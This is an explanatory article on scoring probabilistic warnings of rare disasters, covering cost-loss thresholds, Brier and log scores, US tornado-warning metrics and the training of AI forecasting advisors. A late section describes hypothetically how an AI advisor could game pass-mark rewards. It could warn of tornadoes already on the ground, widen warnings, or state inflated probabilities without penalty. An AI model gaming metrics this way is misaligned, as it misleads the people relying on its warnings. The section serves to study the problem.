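# Training AI advisors to give calibrated warnings about rare, high-stakes events

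## What a calibrated warning is, and how forecasts are scored

A warning is a statement that a harmful event is likely enough to justify acting now. Meteorologists, doctors and seismologists issue warnings, and people now also ask AI advisors about such risks. These advisors are systems, mostly built on large language models, that answer in words and can attach a probability to the answer. A good advisor states the level of risk that the evidence supports. An advisor is alarmist if it overstates the risk and complacent if it understates it.

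When an event is rare, it is hard to tell from outcomes which forecast is right. Suppose a town asks two advisors for the chance that the dam above it will fail this year. One answers 1 in 100 and the other 1 in 10,000. The dam had a 99% chance of holding if the first advisor was right, and a 99.99% chance if the second was. If it holds, someone who began the year thinking the two advisors equally likely to be right should now put the chances at about 49.8% for the first and 50.2% for the second. A year of observation provides very little evidence about which is right, even though their answers differ by a factor of a hundred.

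### The probability and the decision to warn

The difference matters because it determines whether the town should move residents out of the lowest streets during the wet months. Suppose the move costs 1 unit and would avert a loss of 200 if the dam failed. Its expected benefit is 200 times the probability of failure, so the move is worthwhile once that probability exceeds 1/200, or 0.5%. At a risk of 1 in 100, the town would spend 1 unit to avert an expected loss of 2, but at 1 in 10,000 it would spend the same to avert an expected loss of 0.02.

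The cost-loss rule is to act when the probability p of the event is greater than the warning threshold C/L, where C is the cost of the precaution and L is the part of the loss that the precaution would avoid. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) traces the set-up to weather research of the 1960s. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof that if the stated probabilities are right, no other threshold does better on average.

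A warning thus depends on both a probability and a judgment about what action it justifies, and either can be wrong. An advisor could correctly put the dam's risk at 0.3% and still give a bad warning by telling the town to move. Economou, Stephenson and colleagues (2016), in *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings*, extend the rule to several levels of warning and keep the same two parts separate. In their method, the best warning depends only on the probabilities and on a table of losses, one for each pairing of warning and outcome. The table differs from person to person, since a forecaster worries about losing credibility after a false alarm, while a householder worries about the flood. When they applied the method to rainfall in Devon, with losses meant for a generic member of the public, it produced more high-level warnings than the tool used by the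 UK's national weather service, the Met Office.

*Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) treats 0.1% as comparable to the estimated probability of an earthquake above magnitude 5.5 near L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before the 2009 earthquake there. At 0.1%, evacuation makes sense only if the losses it would prevent in an earthquake are more than a thousand times its cost. *When are mitigation actions warranted* (2010) analyzed the costs for L'Aquila, found that evacuation is rarely cost-effective, and instead recommended measures for the weakest buildings and those on the poorest soil. The fact that the earthquake happened does not show that 0.1% was too low, since events with that probability do sometimes happen.

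The cost-loss rule also minimises the average loss, but a town that one bad year would bankrupt may care more about the bad year. Stephenson simulated a hazard that strikes on one day in 30, with a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss. The average loss was lowest when the forecaster warned on 8% of the harmless days, while the loss in an unusually bad month was lowest when the forecaster warned on 23% of them. A high rate of warnings is therefore not enough to tell whether a forecaster is alarmist or is following a reasonable policy for somebody who could not recover from a catastrophe.

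### Calibration and discrimination

An advisor is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 2% of the events it gives a 2% probability happen. Discrimination is how well its forecasts separate the cases where the event happens from those where it does not. A well-calibrated advisor can still discriminate poorly, and vice versa.

Suppose 100,000 towns lie below dams. In 10,000 of them the true risk of dam failure within a year is 1 in 100, and in the other 90,000 it is 1 in 10,000. On average 100 dams fail in the first group and 9 in the second, so the base rate, the frequency of failure across all the towns, is 0.109%. An advisor that gives every town this figure is perfectly calibrated but useless as a warning, because the figure never crosses the 0.5% threshold, whatever the state of the dam. If a cheaper precaution lowered the threshold to 0.05%,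 the advisor would tell every town to act, which is no more informative. *Forecast verification*, a guide by meteorologists to testing forecasts, likewise points out that a weather forecast that always repeats the long-term average does not discriminate at all between events and non-events.

Another advisor correctly identifies each town's group and states a probability of 1% or 0.01% accordingly. It is also perfectly calibrated, and at a threshold of 0.5% it warns the 10,000 dangerous towns. A two-by-two table of warnings and events shows the expected result.

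| | Dam fails | Dam holds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 100 (hits) | 9,900 (false alarms) | 10,000 |
| No warning | 9 (misses) | 89,991 (correct negatives) | 90,000 |
| Total | 109 | 99,891 | 100,000 |

The detection rate, the share of events that the advisor warned of, is 100 out of 109, or 92%. The false alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no event followed, is 99%. (The similar-sounding false alarm *rate* divides the same 9,900 false alarms by the 99,891 dams that held, and comes to about 10%. Authors mix the two up often enough that it pays to check.)

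The warnings in this example are justified even though 99% of them are false alarms. The 10,000 precautions cost 10,000 units and the 9 misses cost 1,800, for a total of 11,800. The towns would lose 21,800 with no warnings and spend 100,000 if everyone moved every year. Stephenson's formulas show that warnings are better than never taking precautions when the share of warnings followed by an event is larger than C/L. Here that share is 1% and C/L is 0.5%, so the towns would still be better off with a false alarm ratio of 99.4%. The condition gets harder to meet as events get rarer. Detection rates typically fall toward zero for the most extreme events, and Stephenson shows that a forecaster must then issue warnings much less often than the events occur to do better than issuing none.

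Plain accuracy, the share of yes-or-no calls that turn out right, ranks these advisors in the wrong order. The one that never warns is right 99.9% of the time, compared with 90.1% for the one that nearly halves the losses. Flores and colleagues explain that this happens because accuracy treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which amounts to a warning threshold of 50%. They also used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences held in 2024. At two of the three, more than half of the papers that tested yes-or-no classifiers reported accuracy. Few used a score that grades the probability itself.

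### Two scores that make honesty the best policy

A scoring rule grades a stated probability against the outcome. Here x is the stated probability, p is the probability the forecaster believes, and y is the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is the squared difference, (x − y)². The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. With its sign reversed so that lower is better for both scores, it equals −ln x if the event happens and −ln(1 − x) if it does not.

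Scoring rules use squares or logarithms because scoring by the plain distance between forecast and outcome can reward forecasters for misstating their beliefs. A forecaster who believes an event has probability p and states x expects a distance of p(1 − x) + (1 − p)x, which equals p + (1 − 2p)x. For any p below one half, this is smallest at x = 0, so the forecaster expects the best score from calling any risk under 50% impossible.

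Under the Brier score the same forecaster expects

$$p(1-x)^2 + (1-p)x^2 = (x-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The last term does not depend on x, and the squared term is smallest when x = p. Honesty is therefore optimal, and a departure from it costs exactly (x − p)² on average. Under the log score the expected penalty is −p ln x − (1 − p) ln(1 − x). Its slope with respect to x is

$$\frac{x-p}{x(1-x)},$$

which is negative while x is below p and positive once x is above it, so the minimum is again at x = p. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

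Improper scores have been used in serious research. Earthquake researchers ranked forecasting models with the parimutuel gambling score, which treats each forecast as a bet and scores it against the average bet. Serafini and colleagues proved that this score is improper when three or more models compete. A model scores better by understating a small risk if its competitors overstate it on average, and by overstating the risk if they understate it. They warn that choosing a model this way may lead to false alarms or false reassurance, depending on which other models are in the comparison.

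Properness determines which forecast is best, but not how large the penalty is for each wrong one, and for rare events the two scores differ greatly in that penalty. The table shows the average extra penalty per forecast, in millionths, for stating a different probability when the true risk is 0.1%. Because the two scores have different units, penalties can be compared only within a column.

| Stated risk | Extra Brier penalty | Extra log penalty |
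|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | infinite |
| 0.01% | 0.81 | 1,403 |
| 0.1% (the truth) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2% | 1 | 307 |
| 1% | 81 | 6,738 |

If a disaster happens one time in a thousand, an advisor that declares it impossible loses an average of only one millionth of a point per forecast under the Brier score, compared with an advisor that gives the true probability. As Serafini and colleagues point out, it ties with an advisor that says 0.2% and beats every advisor that says more. Under the log score, its average penalty is infinite, because the disaster sometimes happens and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The log score still doesn't favour alarmism, since it penalises tenfold exaggeration about five times as much as tenfold understatement. The Brier score penalises it a hundred times as much, so a forecaster who is unsure of the order of magnitude has good reason to err low under that score.

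*The problem with the Brier score* treats this as a fatal defect. In its example, the true risk is 1 in 10, and the Brier score ranks a forecast of 0 above a forecast of 1/4, though most people would consider 1/4 the better forecast. The paper concludes that nobody should use the score to calibrate or evaluate forecasts. That goes too far, because a forecast of 1 in 10 would score better on average than either. But forecasters rarely get the risk exactly right, so it still matters how the score ranks inaccurate forecasts.

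The log score has critics too. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compares four agencies' daily forecasts of solar flares in 2016 and 2017. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts were well calibrated and had a better Brier score than those of Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193. But their log score was infinite, which happens when a forecaster gives zero probability to even one outcome that then occurs. The paper quotes the economist Reinhard Selten, who objected to the idea that "small differences between small probabilities should be taken very seriously". He may well be right about film preferences or election margins, but an advisor on disasters mostly has to tell apart probabilities such as 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. Serafini and colleagues suggest the log score where overconfidence could lead to deaths.

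### A score as an average over warning thresholds

The disagreement becomes clearer once one asks who gets hurt by a wrong probability. Imagine many users of the same forecast, each facing a loss of 1 and each with a different price c for the precaution, so that c is also the user's warning threshold. The true risk is p and the advisor states a higher figure, x. Users with thresholds below p act in any case, and users with thresholds above x do not act in any case. Only those in between change their behaviour: they pay c for a precaution worth p, and lose c − p on average. (If x is below p, the users in between go unprotected and lose p − c.) Give each threshold a weight w(c) and add up the losses:

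$$\int_p^x w(c)\,(c-p)\,dc.$$

With a weight of 2 at every threshold, the integral equals (x − p)², the extra Brier penalty. With a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)), it equals the extra log penalty, because the expression under the integral is then the slope found above. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) credits the general idea to a 1966 paper by Shuford and colleagues. Dimitriadis and colleagues state the modern result that, apart from technical conditions that do not matter in practice, every proper score is a weighted average of losses over thresholds. The choice of score therefore determines how much weight goes to the decisions of people who act at different thresholds.

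The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) states that half the expected score is the plain average of the threshold losses. Only 1% of the weight therefore lies on thresholds below 1%, where most warnings of disaster fall. The log score's weight grows without limit as the threshold approaches 0. Each tenfold step down, such as from 1% to 0.1% or from 0.1% to 0.01%, carries about the same weight as the one before, however low the threshold gets. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) checked the log weighting numerically on simulated forecasts, and the weighted threshold losses matched the log score to four decimal places.

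In the example of the 100,000 towns, the advisor that can tell dangerous dams from safe ones reduces the towns' losses by 46% compared with the one that repeats the base rate. Its log penalty is 24% lower, but its Brier score is only 0.8% lower (0.00108 against 0.00109), a difference that could easily be mistaken for noise in a results table.

Another argument for weighting low thresholds heavily is that, in practice, a threshold is often low because the loss is huge. The imagined users all face a loss of 1, so a user with a threshold of 0.1% has a very cheap precaution. If every user instead pays the same price for the precaution and the losses differ, each user's regret has to be divided by their threshold c, and the Brier score's even weighting becomes a weight proportional to 1/c. Near zero, that is almost the same as the log score's weighting.

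There are other options besides these two. Buja and colleagues proposed a family of scores that weights each threshold c in proportion to c^(α−1)(1 − c)^(β−1), where α and β shift the weight toward higher or lower thresholds. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applies this family to AI agents that state their chance of completing a task, and tries α = 2 and β = 4, which favors low thresholds. But with α = 2 the weight falls to zero at c = 0, and only about 0.1% of it lies below a threshold of 1%, a tenth of what the Brier score puts there. A score tilted toward low probabilities in this way can be almost insensitive to rare disasters. Flores and colleagues instead average only over the thresholds that a decision-maker finds plausible, in response to medical statisticians who objected that the Brier score counts thresholds no clinician would use. For the dam,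 one could average over thresholds from 0.1% to 2%, but someone would have to specify the precautions and the losses in advance.

### From a score to a reward

Reinforcement learning can use a score to train a model. Each of the model's answers gets a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) train a model this way on questions about news events. The model reads what was available before a cutoff date and writes eight separate answers, each with its reasoning and a final probability. The reward for each answer is a proper score, computed from its probability and the known outcome. The procedure subtracts the average of the eight rewards from each one, so that answers above the average become more likely and those below it less likely. The researchers also clip every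 probability to between 0.1% and 99.9%, which keeps the log reward finite but gives the model no reward for distinguishing a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 10,000.

The proofs that honest forecasts score best hold for such training only on average over many outcomes. An event with a 0.1% risk fails to happen 999 times in 1,000, and each time the update favours the lowest of the eight answers. When the event does happen, the update favours higher answers much more strongly, but until then the model has been trained only to lower its estimates.

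Real disasters add three problems. First, there are few outcomes to score. Detecting that an advisor states a small risk at twice its true value can take many thousands of forecasts, and there aren't that many comparable dams. Second, the outcomes come late. A forecast can be scored only when someone can observe the result, so for a catastrophe that may or may not happen this century, the reward arrives long after people have used the advice. Third, the warning itself can change the outcome. Moving people out of the lowest streets doesn't affect whether the dam fails, but lowering the reservoir can. If a warning persuades engineers to lower it and the dam then holds, the record shows a warning and no disaster, just as it would after a false alarm. Hospital alarms that prompt early treatment create the same ambiguity. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues,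 2026), a survey of the field, lists this feedback from forecasts to the events they concern among the problems that still need methods.

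## Tornado warnings in the United States, 1884 to today

Tornado warnings don't have the problems that make it hard to learn from most disasters. The United States has about 1,200 tornadoes a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tornadoes* (2025). Forecasters usually find out soon afterwards whether a warning was right, and a warning doesn't affect whether a tornado forms. Even so, forecasters and their critics have argued since 1884 about how to score the warnings.

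### Finley's forecasts and Gilbert's reply

In the spring of 1884 Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps tested whether he could forecast tornadoes from weather maps. Twice a day he declared conditions in each of 18 districts favorable or unfavorable for tornadoes, usually for the next eight hours. He had 28 hits, 72 false alarms, 23 misses and 2,680 correct negatives (Murphy 1996, *The Finley Affair*). Finley reported that 96.6% of his forecasts came true.

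Two months later G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time. He proposed a ratio that leaves out correct forecasts of no tornado and divides the hits by all the cases in which a tornado was forecast, observed or both. Finley's ratio was 28/(28 + 72 + 23), or 0.228. Later meteorologists reinvented the ratio at least twice, and it is now known as the critical success index.

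Gilbert thought his first measure was far from fair, because it gives higher scores for common events than for rare ones. His second version deducts the hits expected by chance. Placing 100 tornado forecasts at random among the 2,803 occasions would produce 1.8 hits on average, and subtracting these from both the top and the bottom of the fraction lowers Finley's score to 0.216. The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed another measure the same year, the detection rate minus the false alarm rate (the share of tornado-free occasions on which Finley forecast a tornado).

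| | Finley | Never warn | Always warn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.6% | 98.2% | 1.8% |
| Detection rate | 55% | 0% | 100% |
| False alarm ratio | 72% | none (no warnings) | 98.2% |
| Critical success index | 0.228 | 0 | 0.018 |
| Peirce's measure | 0.523 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the simple scores is easy to game. A forecaster can get the best accuracy by never warning, a perfect detection rate by always warning, and a perfect false alarm ratio by issuing a single warning when a tornado is already in plain view. The critical success index and Peirce's measure are harder to game this way because never warning and always warning both score close to zero.

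They still push the forecaster toward a particular warning threshold. Write the critical success index as H/(E + F), where H is the number of hits, E the number of tornadoes and F the number of false alarms. One more warning, in a case where the chance of a tornado is p, adds p to the expected hits and 1 − p to the expected false alarms. The index goes up if

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{H}{E+F}.$$

With Finley's score of 0.228 on the right-hand side, the extra warning raises the expected score whenever p is above 19%. The same reasoning for Peirce's measure gives a threshold equal to the base rate, 1.8%. Neither threshold depends on how much harm a tornado does or how disruptive it is to take shelter, because both come from the arithmetic of the scores.

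The cost-loss rule is a better way to judge Finley's forecasts. A tornado followed 28% of his favorable forecasts and 0.9% of his unfavorable ones, so the forecasts were useful to anyone whose warning threshold lay between those two figures. These percentages are for a tornado anywhere in a district, and the risk to a single farm was far smaller. A writer named Nichols came close to this view in 1890. He argued that a probability too low to justify an ordinary forecast could still justify a tornado warning, because what matters is "not simply the likelihood of the event but its relative importance".

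### Three official goals

Under a 1993 law on government performance, the National Weather Service reports three figures for its tornado warnings, each with an annual goal: the detection rate, the false alarm ratio and the lead time, or minutes between the warning and the tornado. Its *GPRA Performance Targets for FY 2007 President's Budget* gives the results for fiscal year 2005. The detection rate was 75% against a goal of 73%, and the lead time met its goal of 13 minutes. The false alarm ratio missed its goal of 73%, at 77%. The agency wrote that with the technology of the day, more detection meant more false alarms, and that emergency managers and the media found these "tolerable" in return for longer lead times and better detection.

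That attitude changed after the spring of 2011, when tornadoes killed hundreds of people in Alabama and in Joplin, Missouri. After official reviews of the disasters, some people called for fewer false alarms because they believed the public had stopped taking warnings seriously. The National Weather Service office in Birmingham, Alabama, for example, stepped up its research into reducing false alarms while keeping its detection rate high.

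Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, checked what followed every warning from 1986 to 2016. They counted a tornado as detected only if the warning came before it touched down, which let them use one definition for all 31 years. By this measure, forecasters detected 26% of tornadoes in 1986 and 70% in 2011. The figure was 63% in 2012, 53% in 2013 and 50% in 2016. The share of tornadoes that got no warning at all rose from 21% in 2011 to 36% in 2016.

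The average lead time for tornadoes with advance warning also fell, from 18.8 minutes in 1986 to 2011 to 15.6 minutes in 2012 to 2016. This was partly because forecasters began to issue warnings that lasted about 30 minutes, where 45 had been common.

The false alarm ratio improved less. It was 75% in 2008, and Barnes, who studied tornado false alarms, found that it had barely changed in twenty years. *The Tornado Warning Mess* (2024), a Mike Smith Enterprises Blog post by a critic of the Weather Service, reports an average of 69.4% for 2016 to 2020 and a ratio of 66% for 2022.

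### A moved threshold or a loss of skill

If more tornadoes occur without a warning, forecasters may have become worse at recognising them, or they may now want more evidence before issuing one. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no decisions made on uncertain evidence, can distinguish between these explanations.

Imagine that a forecaster boils down the radar images, spotter reports and everything else about a storm to a single number, the weight of evidence. Storms that produce tornadoes tend to have higher numbers than storms that don't, but the two groups overlap. Brooks and Correia assume that each group follows a bell curve and that both curves have the same spread. The distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"). It stands for skill, since better radar or better science would move the curves apart. The forecaster warns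 whenever the evidence is above a threshold t, measured from the peak of the tornado-free curve. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, then

$$\text{detection rate} = \Phi(d' - t), \qquad \text{false alarm rate} = \Phi(-t).$$

Applying the inverse of Φ to both rates and subtracting the second result from the first leaves only d′, because t cancels. Two years with the same d′ but different rates therefore differ only in the threshold.

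The false alarm rate depends on how many storms forecasters considered and correctly left without a warning, but the records don't include that number. Brooks and Correia therefore assume that one in ten of the storms considered produces a tornado. They call this choice arbitrary but say it affects the numbers more than the pattern.

Their figures allow a rough calculation. Between 2008 and 2011 forecasters gave advance warning of about 66% of tornadoes, taking the average of the yearly figures, with a false alarm ratio near 75%. That works out to a d′ of 1.18. Now keep d′ the same and raise the threshold until the detection rate drops to 51%, the average for 2013 to 2016. For every 1,000 storms, the model gives:

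| | 2008–11 | Same skill, higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Tornadoes with a warning | 66 | 51 |
| Tornadoes without one | 34 | 49 |
| False alarms | 197 | 110 |
| False alarm ratio | 75% | 68% |
| Critical success index | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Chance of a tornado at the threshold | 12% | 18% |

The predicted false alarm ratio of 68% is close to the 69.4% for 2016 to 2020, so a higher warning threshold could explain nearly all of the change without any loss of skill. Brooks and Correia reach the same conclusion from their yearly plots, where the points after 2012 move along a line of constant d′ toward fewer correct warnings and fewer false alarms. The calculation attributes the whole drop to the threshold, though shorter warnings may have caused part of it.

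The false alarm ratio understates the change. In the model, it drops by only seven points while the number of false alarms falls by almost half, because the number of hits falls too. For each additional tornado that struck without warning, people were spared about six false alarms. Whether this was a good trade depends on how much harm each does, and Brooks and Correia knew of no work that had estimated this. Under the cost-loss rule, raising the threshold from 12% to 18% would make sense if the burden of taking shelter had grown by half relative to the harm it prevents, but that had not happened.

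Other evidence points to a deliberate change. The mix of weak and strong tornadoes was about the same before and after 2012, and explains less than a tenth of the fall in detection. Quieter years can't explain the change either, because forecasters do better on both detection and false alarms during big outbreaks, so a run of quiet years should have brought more false alarms as well as more misses. Warnings for severe thunderstorms, which had not drawn the same complaints, changed little or not at all in 2012. No national policy had changed, but Kennedy, Brooks and Correia found in *NWS Tornado Warnings* that the shift started in the Weather Service's Central region, which includes Joplin, and reached the Southern and Eastern regions a year later.

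Glahn (2005) summarises an analysis by Brooks that suggests an earlier move, in which the threshold appeared to fall during the 1990s. Detection improved a great deal in those years, while false alarms rose slightly. By contrast, the gains of the early 1990s came with a higher d′, and Brooks and Correia attributed these gains to a new network of weather radars.

### Which goals the Weather Service met

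The Commerce Department's inspector general published *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025), by the Institute for Defense Analyses, an outside research organisation. It compares the tornado warning results with the current goals: a detection rate of at least 72%, a lead time of at least 13 minutes and a false alarm ratio of at most 71%. The Weather Service had met the false alarm goal in 9 of the 12 years since 2011 but had missed the other two goals every year. In 2005 it had met the detection and lead time goals but missed the false alarm goal.

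The model above may explain why the Weather Service keeps missing at least one of its goals. With a d′ of 1.18, a threshold that just meets the false alarm goal gives advance warning of about 56% of tornadoes. The official detection rate would be higher, because it gives partial credit for warnings issued while a tornado is on the ground, but probably still below the 72% goal. Forecasters can change which goal they miss by moving the threshold, but they would need more skill to meet them all.

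The lead time goal has other defects. Since fiscal year 2008, the Weather Service has divided each tornado into one-minute segments and averaged the segments' lead times, counting any segment without a warning as zero. Its public documents define lead time more simply, as the time from the warning to the start of the tornado. Bewley and colleagues cite a 16-minute tornado near Dallas in December 2022. The warning came 7 minutes after it touched down, yet the official lead time was 2.65 minutes. They calculate that the method makes the overall figure 12% better than the simpler definition would. Luck also raises the figure, since each extra minute that a fully warned tornado stays on the ground adds 30 seconds to its lead time.

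Warnings for the strongest tornadoes, those rated 3 or higher on a damage scale from 0 to 5, have met the lead time goal since 2008. These are only 3% of all tornadoes, so whether the Weather Service meets the goal overall depends mostly on the weaker ones. Brooks and Correia found that most of the drop in detection after 2011 was among tornadoes rated 0 or 1. The change is therefore less alarming than it appears from the overall figures, though the lead time for tornadoes with advance warning fell at every level of strength.

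### Do false alarms cost lives?

The argument for the higher threshold is that people who have heard many false alarms may ignore a correct warning. This is called the "cry wolf" effect, and it is similar to alarm fatigue in hospitals. If the effect is large, a forecaster who issues fewer warnings could save lives even while missing more tornadoes.

The strongest evidence for a cry-wolf effect comes from casualty records. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 across areas with different false alarm ratios, using a regression to hold other factors constant. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher. They also found that lead time mattered about as much as false alarms. They concluded that the Weather Service could not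 expect to reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by detecting fewer tornadoes to avoid false alarms. This evidence therefore gives little support to what happened in 2012.

Casualty records can't show whether anyone ignored a warning. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed 804 people by telephone within about a month of a tornado or tornado warning in their county. People in counties with a higher false alarm ratio were less likely to have taken protective action, which fits the casualty study. But the county's ratio did not predict how common people believed false alarms to be. False alarms seem unlikely to make people complacent if they don't notice them, so some other difference between the counties may explain the result. Only 11% of the sampled households responded, and the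 respondents were older than the general population.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found that neither the number of tornado warnings in a county nor the share that were false alarms predicted whether people said they had taken action. They surveyed about 4,000 people in the southeastern states and matched each one to their county's warning record. In the average respondent's county, 87% or 88% of warnings had been false alarms, but people guessed 39%, and their guesses were almost uncorrelated with the actual figures. Those who believed false alarms were frequent were slightly more likely to say they had acted. Asked how a false alarm would affect them, 58% agreed that they would be more likely to listen to the next warning, although 44% said they would be more critical of it.

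Respondents might not do what they said they would. The county figures are also noisy, because an average county had only about a dozen warnings in five years. Three in ten respondents lived in a county where every warning had been a false alarm. A county's false-alarm ratio is therefore a poor measure of how trustworthy its forecasters are, and the noise could hide a real effect.

Lim and colleagues also review earlier work, which is just as divided. In an experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn on winter weather warnings, a lower false alarm ratio did not significantly increase the share of people who followed the advice. Ripberger and colleagues found that false alarms reduced trust in the Weather Service and people's intention to respond to future tornadoes. But they found that missed tornadoes did the same, and a higher warning threshold leads to more misses. A moderate cry-wolf effect remains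 possible, but nobody has shown one large enough to justify withholding warnings, as forecasters did.

### The same goals as a reward for an AI advisor

Suppose a developer trained an AI advisor to issue tornado warnings and gave it one point for a detection rate of at least 72% and another for a false alarm ratio of at most 71%. If the advisor were about as skilled as human forecasters, it could not earn both points. It could earn the first by warning about every storm, or the second by warning only about the most obvious ones. Both strategies earn the same reward, so the advisor could end up warning too often or too rarely, depending on which one it happened to learn first.

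Rewarding every improvement in the two rates, instead of setting pass marks, would remove the incentive to go to extremes. The goals would still conflict over individual storms. An extra warning can only help the detection rate, but if the false alarm ratio is 71%, the warning improves that ratio only when the chance of a tornado is above 29%. Warning of a storm with a 20% chance would therefore help the first rate and hurt the second. The developer would have to decide how much each rate counts, which amounts to choosing a warning threshold without considering the harm from missed tornadoes and false alarms. With pass marks and an annual tally, the best decision would also depend on the time of year, because an advisor close to its false alarm limit in November would do best not to warn of a storm that it would have warned of in March.

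Such a reward also gives the advisor no reason to state honest probabilities. Suppose one advisor says 20% when the risk is 20% and warns at 20% or above, while another doubles every small risk and warns at 40% or above. They issue the same warnings and earn the same reward, but the second advisor's probabilities will mislead anyone who reads them. To catch the exaggeration, the developer would have to collect the probabilities and check their calibration. NOAA, the Weather Service's parent agency, mentions in its reply to the inspector general that it is working on software that would offer forecasters probabilities of this kind.

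An advisor trained on the official definitions could also engage in reward hacking, which means gaining reward in a way that doesn't serve the reward's purpose. It could gain lead time by issuing warnings for tornadoes already on the ground. It could also make each warning cover a larger area for a longer time, because a bigger warning is more likely to contain a tornado and still counts as only one false alarm if it doesn't. And it would have no reason to take special care over violent tornadoes. Weather Service staff have raised this last problem. Schoor, Gibbs and Camp (2018), in *Reevaluating Performance in the Statistical Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, object that the measures ignore a tornado's strength. Sherburn, Nagele and Treadway (2024), in *Warning Performance Analytics through the Lens of a Tornado's Lifecycle*, object that the goals stay the same however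 much damage a tornado does. Human forecasters have long done better on strong tornadoes anyway, partly because the evidence for these is clearer and presumably also because forecasters care about the people in the way.

One remedy would be to reward the advisor for lives saved, but it would have few deadly tornadoes to learn from. Bewley and colleagues recommended that NOAA develop a measure based on deaths, and NOAA agreed only in part. It replied that fewer than 1.5% of tornadoes kill anyone, and that half of those kill one person. At about 1,200 tornadoes a year, that is fewer than 20 deadly ones across the whole country.

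## How many outcomes it takes to expose an exaggerated small risk

Fewer than 20 deadly tornadoes a year provide little evidence for judging a forecaster, and larger disasters provide even less. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue that no realistic record would be enough for small risks. Their essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, is about estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, but one of its arguments would apply to any rare event. Suppose one forecaster puts a risk at 1% and another at 1 in a million. The first could be exaggerating rare dangers ten-thousandfold and still have the better track record, only because of slightly better forecasts on everyday questions. Narayanan and Kapoor say that no scoring rule penalizes this enough, and that a habit of overestimating small risks is "simply empirically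 undetectable".

### Two forecasters who answer different questions

Narayanan and Kapoor support this with a thought experiment. Forecasters F and G each predict a different set of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know every true probability. F always reports it, and so does G, except that G reports 1% when the true probability is lower. For F to have a 95% chance of the better average score, they estimate that each forecaster would need to make around a hundred million forecasts with the log score, or around a trillion with the Brier score.

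These numbers follow from G's floor, ε, and the true probability, p. When p is below ε, G's expected Brier penalty is larger than F's by (ε − p)², which averages ε²/3 over the range from 0 to ε. Only a share ε of all questions fall in that range, so the average gap over the whole record is ε³/3, or a third of a millionth when ε is 1%. The same steps give a gap of about ε²/4 for the log score, or 25 millionths.

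Individual scores vary far more than this gap, because a forecaster who correctly says 70% still gets a bad score when the event doesn't happen. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1. The average of N scores then has a standard deviation of √(0.1/N), which must be small compared with the gap. N must therefore grow as the inverse square of the gap, which is 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score and 1/ε⁴ for the log score. At a floor of 1%, these equal a trillion and a hundred million, respectively.

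The reasoning is sound, and filling in the constants makes the numbers larger. The Brier score has a variance of 0.04, and F would need about 1.9 trillion forecasts; the log score has a variance of 0.25, and F would need about 2.2 billion. But nearly all of this noise comes from chance on questions unrelated to small risks, and it matters only because F and G answer different questions.

### The same questions for both

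If F and G answer the same questions, their answers and scores are identical on 99% of them, so the luck on those questions cancels out when their scores are compared. Narayanan and Kapoor did not work out this version, and the calculation below is original.

Take the Brier score and a question where p is below ε. Let d be G's penalty minus F's. If the event does not happen, d is ε² − p², a tiny gain for F. If it does happen, d is lower by 2(ε − p), and F loses ground. The mean of d is (ε − p)², as before. Serafini and colleagues give the formula for its variance, which is p(1 − p) times the squared difference between the two possible values, or 4p(1 − p)(ε − p)². Averaged over all questions, with the factor 1 − p dropped because it is close to 1, the variance is

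$$\int_0^{\varepsilon} 4p(\varepsilon-p)^2\,dp = \frac{\varepsilon^4}{3}.$$

For F to have a 95% chance of being ahead after N questions, the expected lead has to be z = 1.645 standard deviations:

$$N\,\frac{\varepsilon^3}{3} = z\sqrt{N\,\frac{\varepsilon^4}{3}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N = \frac{3z^2}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Under the log score, F gains about ε − p on each question where the event doesn't happen and loses ln(ε/p) when it does. The variance is then the integral of p ln²(ε/p) over p from 0 to ε, which is ε²/4, and N is 4z²/ε².

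| With a floor of 1% | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| F's average lead per question | ε³/3 | ε²/4 |
| Variance of one forecaster's score | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Variance of the difference on a shared question | ε⁴/3 | ε²/4 |
| Forecasts needed from each, different questions | 1.9 trillion | 2.2 billion |
| Forecasts needed from each, same questions | 81,000 | 108,000 |

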